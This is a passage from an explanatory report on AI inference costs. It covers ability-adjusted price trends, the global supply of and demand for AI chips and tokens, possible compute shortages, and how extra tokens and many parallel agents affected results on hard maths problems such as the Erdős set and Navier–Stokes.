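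Price indexes also differ in how much weight they give each model. Zhu weights every listing equally, regardless of how many people use it. For 56 models with usage records from the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu's ability-adjusted price fell about 7-fold over a year with equal weights and about 21-fold when weighted by tokens used. Customers buy more from the models whose price for a given ability is falling fastest. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that an unweighted index understates how much typical buyers save.

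Leaked test questions push the estimates the other way. If a benchmark's questions end up in the training data, a small model can score as well as a large one without being as able, which makes the price of ability seem to fall faster than it does. Zhu could check nine of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models, and six showed signs consistent with leaks. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the estimated fall from 40% a year to 29%, or from 59% to 32% if the calculation treats the ability scores as exact. Epoch AI similarly found slower falls on tests with randomised elements, which are harder to train for.

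All these studies also use list prices, but many customers pay less. Zhu notes that caching, batch processing and long-term contracts can lower the price, and that the public record doesn't show how these discounts have changed. Zhu's price per token assumes three input tokens for every output token and no caching, which doesn't match an agent's bill. For the coding agents in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, cached input made up 27% to 38% of spending and fresh input only 12% to 20%. Gundlach and colleagues count cached tokens on SWE-bench Verified, but at current cache prices because they had no historical ones.

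### How a cheaper token can lead to a larger bill

Suppose last year's model costs $20 per million output tokens. For one task it writes 10,000 tokens, of which 9,000 are hidden reasoning and 1,000 are the answer. Ignoring the cost of input tokens, the task costs 20 cents. This year's model costs $10 per million output tokens but writes 39,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer of the same length. At 40,000 tokens in all, the task now costs 40 cents, twice as much as before, even though the price per token has halved.

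Whether the buyer is worse off depends on how often the model succeeds. If the old model finished 40% of such tasks and the new one finishes 80%, a completed task costs 50 cents with either model. The new model then costs half as much per token, twice as much per attempt and the same per success. It is still the better buy if someone has to spend time finding and redoing the failures.

Real bills at the frontier have risen much faster than in this example. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They attribute this to the large amount of extra computing needed for small gains at the top. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as many, the best score costs 10 times as much as before. They cite OpenAI spending about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting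 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. The trend rests on few models, with seven frontier data points for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other tests.

Higher spending also explains part of the apparent progress. Among models that offered the best score for their cost, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond rose about half as fast when cost was held constant. The effect was much smaller for maths and coding, where record scores rose only 12% to 14% faster than cost-adjusted scores.

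Zhu also couldn't establish whether the price per task had fallen. Zhu multiplied list prices by the number of output tokens each model needs to complete Artificial Analysis' set of tests, but those token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026. About two-thirds of the observations apply a count to months before it was measured. The series also includes only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data, so Zhu says it can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

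Epoch AI's finding that the cost per question fell 13-fold is consistent with many customers' bills rising. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest combination of model and reasoning setting that reaches a given score, while a customer who moves to each new flagship model and keeps reasoning on high gets better answers and a larger bill.

### How much comes from hardware, algorithms and competition

Prices fall because chips improve, models need less computing for the same result, and sellers accept smaller profits. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, another LessWrong post, explains that competition can push a price down only until it reaches the cost of running the model, while technical progress can continue for longer.

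Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes of falling prices by looking at open-weight models. Any company can host one, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching a given score with open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. Better hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves about 3.2 for algorithms. The cost across all models fell 5.3-fold, and they attribute the difference, a factor of about 1.15, to competition.

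| Factor in the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms, including smaller models | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Gundlach and colleagues base the hardware factor on an outside trend from Epoch AI, in which the performance that a dollar buys improves by about 30% a year. They treat this as a 30% fall in cost, which gives a factor of 1.43, but 30% more performance per dollar gives 1.3. Correcting this raises the algorithm factor only from 3.2 to 3.5. A bigger problem is that the trend measures arithmetic speed, and hardware tests show that recent chips have improved much more at serving models than at arithmetic. The hardware factor is therefore probably too low and the algorithm factor too high, at least for providers that have moved to the newest racks.

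Du's estimate of hardware's share of the fall in cost is even lower, at −0.9%. The remaining terms include a residual of 103.7%, which Du interprets as software and better model design. But the residual covers everything the other terms don't explain, which would include any fall in profit margins, so Du's result is weak evidence about algorithms in particular.

The algorithm factor of about 3 depends on which models are in the sample. Across all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, not just the best-value ones, the cost fell only 1.2-fold a year (interval 0.6 to 2.4). That is less than the assumed gain from hardware, so it would leave no gain to attribute to algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues compare their factor with a study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency on constant hardware, but that gain took from 2023 to 2025, which is about 1.8-fold a year.

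None of these studies measures the effect of smaller models separately. Gundlach and colleagues count it under algorithms, together with better training data and mixture-of-experts designs. Epoch AI's price table allows a rough estimate. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored 44% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and cost $60 per million tokens in late 2021. In September 2024, a Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 64% and cost $0.08. The price fell 750-fold and the number of weights 58-fold. If the cost of running a model is proportional to its size, smaller size explains a factor of 58, and chips, serving software and profit margins together explain the remaining factor of 13.

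In Zhu's data, too, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini together account for about 64% of the fall in September 2025, and two small versions of GPT-4.1 account for nearly all of the fall in May. Small models have clearly played a large part, but it is uncertain how much of this is due to the training methods that make them good and how much to companies choosing to sell them cheaply.

The effect of competition is the least certain of the three. The estimate for AIME is more than twice the one for GPQA Diamond, and each is the ratio of two uncertain numbers. Du found a break in the price trend in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, down from $30 for GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a model at $0.14. The timing suggests a price war, though both companies may also have found cheaper ways to run their models.

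DeepSeek's R1 raises the same difficulty. It entered the market in early 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15, and Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power rather than cost. R1's price shows that a capable reasoning model didn't have to be priced at $15, but o1 may have been a larger model that cost more to run. Without the laboratories' cost data, outsiders can't tell whether a high price reflects a large margin or a model that is expensive to run.

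### Cheaper for the same ability, dearer at the frontier

People who expect AI to keep getting cheaper can point to Epoch AI's figure of a 13-fold fall in cost per year, which Tom's Hardware describes as four times as fast as the fall for DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as for lithium batteries. They can also point out that the most advanced abilities get cheaper fastest. FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, long seemed to be an exception because the cost barely moved between 2025 and 2026, but it dropped steeply in mid-2026.

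The savings extend to practical work. GPT-5.6 Luna costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's flagship eleven weeks earlier. In Kaliaperumal's comparison of OpenAI's own results, Luna beat GPT-5.5 on 7 of 10 benchmarks of agent and professional work. But it lost on 14 of the 23 benchmarks overall, and on a test of recalling details from long texts it scored 41% to GPT-5.5's 82%. A price series based on a single score would make Luna look like a full replacement for GPT-5.5, which it isn't for people who work with long documents.

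The argument that useful AI is getting more expensive concerns the newest models. The best evidence for it is that the cost of running the best model rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year and that Du found no downward trend in flagship prices. The last small improvement in quality can be especially expensive. Kaliaperumal reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Claude Fable 5's best result on a coding benchmark at half the cost per task.

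The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that rising inference costs may persist. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord, agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that further training doesn't seem to pack more of those steps into each token. It adds that there is little evidence on how this kind of training scales, and that the training has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

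Most of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different purchases. If a task costs $100 on today's best model, $10,000 pays for 100 such tasks. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, the same money would buy 500 to 1,000 tasks of the same difficulty a year later. Spent on that year's best model, at the setting that gives its top score, it would buy between 5 and 33 attempts at harder tasks. The first estimate rests on much more data than the second. If Epoch AI's slower rate of price decline for older abilities is right, the number of tasks of the original difficulty that the money buys would still grow nearly 5-fold a year after the initial, faster growth.

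## Estimates of world supply and demand for tokens

A lower price per token widens the use of AI only if the world has enough chips to produce the extra tokens. Better hardware helps lower the price and increase the supply. An operator who replaces old racks with ones that produce twice as many tokens per dollar can run twice as many agents for the same money, or cut prices and attract new work. If it cost two dollars to have an agent check a code change, a software company might check only the risky changes, but at 20 cents it might check every routine change too. The number of agents the world could run at once depends on how many chips exist and how many tokens each can produce.

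### Counting the chips

Chip makers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so researchers estimate the number from revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how this works for Nvidia, the largest seller. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, and its executives say roughly how much came from each generation of chip. Epoch AI divides each generation's revenue by an estimated average price to get the number of chips. For the third quarter of 2025, it estimates about 541,000 B300s at $43,000 each, or $23 billion in total. Google gets its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so the estimate for Google starts from Broadcom's revenue. The estimate for Amazon relies mainly on a number the company disclosed, and the estimate for Huawei relies on outside analysts.

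Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts different chips in "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. A B300 counts as about 2.5. Makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because chips take time to install. The article estimates that 16 million were in operation if the delay was three months and 12 million if it was six.

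The estimates can be quite inaccurate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, while the revenue method gives 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. For the older Hopper chips, it gives 4.3 million, compared with Huang's 4 million. The estimates for other makers are less certain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip fell from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its sales. In most of the published 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Growth rates are more reliable than totals because a constant percentage error doesn't affect them.

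### How fast capacity is growing

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic capacity of all chips sold | 3.3-fold | Since 2022 | 7 months |
| Memory bandwidth of all chips sold | 4.1-fold | Since 2022 | 6 months |
| Arithmetic capacity sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 | 9 months |
| Arithmetic capacity of all chips, latest figure | 2.6-fold | Year to mid-2026 | 9 months |
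| Capacity for agent requests | 4.6-fold | Year to mid-2026 | 5 months |

The 3.3-fold figure (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) is an average that includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total will eventually grow at the same rate, and it is already close, at 2.6-fold a year. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia hadn't recorded any revenue from its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

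Memory bandwidth has grown faster than arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that chips shipped since 2022 have a total bandwidth of about 70 million terabytes a second, which it calculates by multiplying the number of chips of each type by that chip's bandwidth. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, and the H200's memory is faster, so Epoch AI estimated the mix of the two from public reports about production and exports.

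Capacity for agents has grown fastest, increasing 4.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. This estimate uses the Inference Performance Index, which measures how many long agent requests a chip could serve at once. Peak arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, so the same amount of it could serve about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, because newer chips have more memory and faster links between them.

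Better hardware therefore accounts for more of the growth than higher spending does. Capital spending by the big cloud companies is growing about 70% a year. If spending on chips is growing at the same rate, it explains a factor of 1.7, and chips that can serve more agents per dollar explain the remaining factor of 2.7. This split is rough, partly because the index is based on what chips could do in theory, not what operators achieve.

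### How many agents the chips could run

Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated world token supply in the May 2026 article that also gave the formulas for Kimi K2.6, part of a series in which Epoch AI publishes its writers' own views. They applied the formulas, with the corrections from real test runs, to the 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs sold by the end of 2025, assuming that every GPU sat in a 72-GPU rack and served Kimi K2.6. Those GPUs would fill about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, and they make up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

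Emberson and Sevilla set a minimum of 35 output tokens a second for each user after spot checks of commercial services in spring 2026, when GPT-5.5 ran at 30 to 35 tokens a second and Claude Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45. Dividing the total supply by 35 gives the number of agents that could write at once.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | World output (tokens/s) | Agents at 35 tokens/s each |
|---|---|---|
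| 8,000 | 20 billion | About 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | About 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | About 14 million |

Prompts get 16 times longer from the top row to the bottom, but supply falls 40-fold because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. The top row describes ordinary chat, so its figure of 570 million is better read as a number of conversations. SemiAnalysis recorded coding sessions with a median of 142,000 input tokens per turn, which is closest to the bottom row.

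But the bottom row is too low for agents, because the formulas leave out the reuse of cached text. With caching, the speed of reading from memory becomes the limit, and the same fitted values give a rough estimate of it. At 35 tokens a second, each step can last 28.6 milliseconds. A fixed delay takes 5 of these, and in the remaining 23.6 a rack working at 30% of its peak bandwidth can read about 4.1 terabytes. The weights account for 0.5 terabytes, and each agent's cache is about 4.5 gigabytes, so a rack can read the caches of about 800 agents in each step. Across 48,000 racks, that makes about 38 million agents, or 1.3 billion tokens a second. Speculative decoding could raise this number, while processing each agent's new text would lower it.

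Judging by a hardware test, 38 million may be much too low. The news site Forkast reported that GB300 racks served 91,507 agents per megawatt in Artificial Analysis' AgentPerf benchmark, at a minimum of 20 tokens a second. By Epoch AI's figures, the 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs have a combined maximum power draw of more than 4 gigawatts, enough to serve about 400 million agents at that rate. That is probably too high, because chips usually draw less than their maximum, GB200s have less memory than GB300s, and the test required only 20 tokens a second, not 35. The result also depends on which model is run.

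Several other adjustments would raise or lower the totals. Including the other 60% of the world's computing capacity would increase the supply, though older chips are much less suited to long contexts. Excluding chips that don't serve customers would reduce it. About half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). And if every rack fell as far short of the formulas as the GB200 rack that SemiAnalysis tested, the 20 billion in the top row would drop to less than 4 billion, though SemiAnalysis ran its test at a faster speed per user.

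Adults typically read about 240 words a minute, or roughly 5 tokens a second, so about 100 million people would have to read without a break to keep up with even the lowest estimate, 500 million tokens a second.

### How many tokens people want

Actual traffic is well below these supply figures. Epoch AI cites Google's claim that it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, and the newsletter Exponential View's estimate that all providers together process 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both figures almost certainly include input tokens, while the supply figures count only output. With eight input tokens for every output token, 5 billion tokens include about 560 million output tokens, less than 3% of the 20 billion that the Blackwell chips could produce for such requests. At a ratio of 128 to one, they include about 39 million, or 8% of the lowest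 supply estimate. The Blackwell chips could handle all of this traffic even if every request went to a trillion-weight model.

The case for a shortage depends on many more people using AI as heavily as the heaviest users do now. Emberson and Sevilla take software engineers as their example. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per employee per day, assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. Apple reportedly allows some engineers to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of engineers, about 14 million people, each used 1 million to 25 million output tokens a day, they would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

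The top of that range is very unlikely to describe current demand. Apple's $300 is a daily limit, and most people with a spending limit don't reach it every day. If 14 million engineers did spend $300 on each of 250 working days, they would spend more than $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $45 billion in May 2026. The bottom of the range is more plausible, but Meta is a rich technology company with strong reasons to use AI heavily, and the typical engineer elsewhere probably uses much less. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out everyone who isn't a software engineer.

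The growth rate of about 10-fold a year comes from Google's and Exponential View's token counts, and several things may inflate it. The counts mix small models with large ones, so growth in cheap search summaries looks the same as growth in expensive coding agents. They also include input, which in long agent sessions is mostly cheap cached text. Prices changed a lot over the same period, so part of the growth is a response to cheaper tokens. Forecasting a shortage requires the growth in demand for a model of fixed size at a fixed price, which nobody has measured.

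### Is a shortage near?

In the article's forecast, supply grows 3.4-fold a year and demand 10-fold, so demand gains on supply by a factor of about 2.9 a year. The time until demand catches up is then

years = ln(supply / demand) / ln(10 / 3.4)

The table applies this to both ends of the demand range, treating the supply and demand estimates as if they were for the same date.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | If demand is 200 million tokens/s | If demand is 4 billion tokens/s |
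|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 3.2 years | Less than 5 months |
| 128,000 | 10 months | Already short |

Depending on the assumptions, the shortage has already begun or is more than four years away. It is near at both levels of demand only for long contexts, where the supply estimate is most pessimistic. If supply is 1.3 billion tokens a second, the figure for agents with cached text, and grows 4.6-fold a year, the shortage at the lower level of demand is about two and a half years away rather than 10 months. At the higher level, this supply is already too small. If the AgentPerf result is closer to the truth, a shortage is further off at both levels.

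Market prices are better evidence of a shortage than token counts. The cost of renting a GPU for an hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though the world's computing capacity was growing quickly and newer chips should have made older ones cheaper to rent. Anthropic cut usage quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling about every month. That rate can't last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold rise in a year, and few people have these researchers' access to models. But it suggests that people who already use agents heavily can still find uses for many more tokens.

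These signs suggest a shortage at the companies whose models are most in demand, but not necessarily a worldwide shortage of chips, because most chips are outside those companies.

Emberson and Sevilla also argue that a shortage would not necessarily cut ordinary users off from AI. If the largest models become scarce, their prices will rise, and companies will reserve them for work that justifies the expense, such as coding. Everyone else will use smaller models, which will soon match today's frontier models. Price records support this for a fixed level of ability.

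But smaller models save less hardware than their size suggests, because they often need more tokens, as the OckBench results showed. The argument also applies only to what people can do with AI today. If the newest models can do valuable work that older ones can't, a shortage would still limit who gets to use them.

### Who gets the capacity

At the end of 2025, five leading laboratories had computing capacity equivalent to about 6 million H100s, or 38% of the 16 million probably in operation worldwide. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, 0.6 million. The rest ran other companies' models, openly available models, image and video generators, and systems such as the one that picks posts for an Instagram feed.

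OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry, so their share of the world's computing capacity is rising. They can expand their services faster than the world adds chips by outbidding other users. In an example from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling, they would need the world to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, from a level that was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

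Customers can already pay for priority through the fast modes, which leave less capacity for everyone else. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that, since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. People elsewhere can still use much of it over the internet.

People can run open-weight models without going through the laboratories. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. The gap is larger in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

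Few people can run those models at home, however. Kimi K2.6 needs 500 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone. A gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes can hold at most 64 billion weights at half a byte each, and fewer when it also stores the KV cache. The four-month lag therefore applies to companies that rent or own servers, and to customers of the many firms that host open models. The lag is longer for consumer hardware. Microsoft's Phi 4, which has 14 billion weights and needs only about 7 gigabytes at half a byte each, beat GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond 21 months after GPT-4's release. A less able model could have matched GPT-4 sooner, so 21 months is an upper limit on the lag for that test.

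The same model also runs more slowly at home, because no other users share each read of the weights. The delay matters less for an agent that works overnight than for a person waiting for an answer. Running a model at home also removes a point of control, since a provider can cut off an account that misuses its service but can't switch off a copy of the weights on someone else's machine.

### Memory chips and electricity

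Supply can't keep growing 3- or 4-fold a year unless factories and power stations keep up. High-bandwidth memory is already a constraint. Epoch AI found that AI chips used more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory produced worldwide in 2025, and that demand exceeded supply and pushed prices up sharply in early 2026. AI chipmakers can no longer increase output much by taking memory from other buyers, so further growth requires new production lines or memory that moves more data per stack.

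Memory has also become the largest part of an AI chip's cost. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, the four biggest designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Expensive memory limits how cheap agents can get, since agents depend on memory more than chat does. The factories that make the most advanced processors may become a tighter bottleneck over the next few years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in America's AI data centres.

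Early growth was easier because chipmakers could divert existing capacity to AI. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT appeared, mostly for video games, and could quickly switch to AI chips. This helps explain why sales of AI computing capacity grew sixfold in 2023, and why such a jump would be hard to repeat.

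Electricity could be the harder limit, because power plants and grid connections take years to build. Chips equivalent to 15 million H100s need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips, because it also has to power servers, networking and cooling.

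Better chips reduce the electricity needed for each unit of work. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for data-centre power has doubled every ten months. Computing has therefore grown about 3.3-fold a year and power about 2.3-fold, so each watt supports about 1.4 times as much arithmetic as a year before. If no new power became available, arithmetic capacity would grow only about 1.4-fold a year as operators replaced old chips. Capacity to serve agents would grow faster, because recent chips have improved more at that than at arithmetic.

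### Does efficiency lower total use?

If each token takes less hardware and electricity, total use of both could still rise, because people may respond to cheaper tokens by using many more of them. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

Total hardware use is the number of tokens multiplied by the hardware needed per token. If each token needs a third of the hardware it did last year and people use twice as many tokens, total use falls by a third. If they use 10 times as many, it more than triples. Total use has clearly risen while efficiency improved. The world's token count has been growing about 10-fold a year and its AI computing capacity about 3-fold. If the share of chips used for serving stayed the same, the hardware needed per token would have fallen to about a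 third of its previous level each year.

That doesn't prove that efficiency caused the rise. Models became more capable over the same period, and many customers started using coding agents because the agents had begun to work well. Emberson and Sevilla expect cheaper tokens to create new demand but don't measure how much. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to see how customers respond when an unchanged model's price falls, but companies rarely change a model's price.

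While capacity is short, the distinction has little effect on the number of agents at work. If a software improvement frees a tenth of a provider's chips, other customers will use them. Similarly, a data centre with a fixed power supply draws about as much electricity after an upgrade but runs more agents. Greater efficiency would reduce total use only if people ran out of work worth the price of the tokens, and rising GPU rents in 2026 suggest they hadn't.

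## Experiments on what more and faster tokens do for capability

Extra tokens can be used to run more agents, and they can also help a given model solve problems it would otherwise fail. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or try the same problem many times if someone can pick out the good attempt. Many agents can also divide a problem between them and share what they find. Tokens are also used in training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. The model generates these attempts through inference, so cheaper inference allows more training on the same budget. Faster models may also speed up AI research, which leads to better models.

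Lower prices help with all of these. Higher speed helps mainly with long reasoning and research, since slow copies of a model can make separate attempts and practice runs in parallel.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

On many tests, a reasoning model's score rises by about the same number of points each time its reasoning budget grows tenfold. Ord infers this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* from the chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. o1's score on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, rose from about 20% to 80% when it used 100 times as much computing to answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved at almost the same rate on another version of the test. If answering a question costs 10 cents when the model scores 20%, it costs about $1 at 50% and $10 at 80%. Some models stop improving before they reach 80%.

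Newer models still offer this trade. Kaliaperumal compared 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting in the GPT-5.6 family, using scores and costs per task from Artificial Analysis. For six of them, another combination scored at least as well for no more money. Those six included every setting of the mid-sized model, Terra, so its buyers would have done better to switch to Luna or Sol. If each model had five settings, only one of the six belonged to Luna or Sol, so buyers of those two nearly always got a higher score by paying for more reasoning.

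The method for choosing between repeated attempts limits how much they help. Kaliaperumal tested this with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 100 grade-school maths problems. With one answer per problem, the model got 58 right. Taking the most common of four answers raised that to 62, a difference that could easily be chance. But at least one of the four answers was right on 79 problems, so on 17 problems voting gave a wrong answer when a correct one was available. Having the model check the candidate answers also gave 62.

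Choosing better among a model's answers doesn't help if none of them is correct. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on its FrontierMath problems 32 times, and *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* concluded that even 100 more attempts wouldn't solve many more problems. On the hardest tier, two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six of 48 problems, and eight different problems between them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Newer models have since passed both results.

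### Open problems on a fixed budget

Mathematicians can avoid the selection problem by asking for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A wrong attempt still costs money but can't be mistaken for a right one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to test models on 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

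Each model got one attempt per problem, which ended when the model found a proof or disproof or reached $300 or 72 hours of working time. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. At $300 per attempt, 68 attempts come to about $10,000 per solution.

The $300 limit was less strict than intended. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the test software charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. It also solved a third problem for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the score because it exceeded the limit. The software also overstated how much money Astra had left, so the model might have paced itself differently with the right figure.

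Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, giving it larger budgets and changing some of the agent's setup. Astra solved five problems across all the attempts.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
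| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

All of this took more than $220,000 of computing, or about $44,000 per solved problem, over four times as much per problem as in the official run. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems solved none of them. If Astra solves a problem one time in three, it will still fail three attempts in a row about 30% of the time, so the 56 may well include another problem like 548 or 571.

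The successful attempts mostly cost around $15 an hour, so the $300 budget lasted about 20 of the 72 hours allowed. Cheaper tokens would have let Astra work for longer. Faster tokens at a proportionally higher price would not have improved the score, because at Ultrafast's sixfold rate the $218 solution would have cost about $1,300.

The Lean requirement probably makes the scores too low. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model's solution to an earlier Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Much of the budget may therefore go on translating proofs into Lean. However, the test counts failures, which company announcements usually leave out. Astra's earlier solutions to ten open problems cost about $2,000, but thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics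 Problems* notes that this excludes any failed attempts. The two official Erdős solutions cost $465 when failed attempts are also excluded.

Better models soon achieved more than repeated attempts had. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The budgets aren't comparable, but the limit Astra reached in August was clearly due to the model rather than the problems.

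### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI spent far more on a single question. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents, running on a model not available to the public.

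OpenAI coordinated the agents instead of having them make 10,000 separate attempts. It encouraged different groups to explore different approaches, then used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and fed them back in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

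The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million per agent. Over 88 hours, each agent averaged 41 tokens a second, close to the Standard speed estimated for Astra and far below the 300 tokens a second of its Ultrafast version. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, one for every 48,000 tokens, so most of their output was work between messages.

The true speed may have been higher, because not every agent worked for the whole 88 hours. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, a related problem about fluids without friction, before OpenAI brought in the 10,000. If those 50 hours were part of the 88, most agents had only 38 hours and averaged about 95 tokens a second. If they spent some of that time waiting for tools, they wrote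 even faster the rest of the time.

Even so, the run depended on parallel work, because one agent writing 300 tokens a second would need almost 14 years to produce 130 billion tokens. Many laboratories and companies could assemble this many agents if they could pay for them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

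OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that all 300 billion output tokens, including those used on other problems, would cost $15 million at Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million before counting input tokens, which is over 20,000 times the budget for one Erdős problem.

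It is uncertain how much of the success came from the number of agents, because there was no smaller run to compare it with. OpenAI also had a useful hint, as it started after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had in fact solved a related problem about the Euler equations on 15 August. Scientific American traces their approach to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had realised that an often-ignored term in the equations might be enough to cause a blow-up.

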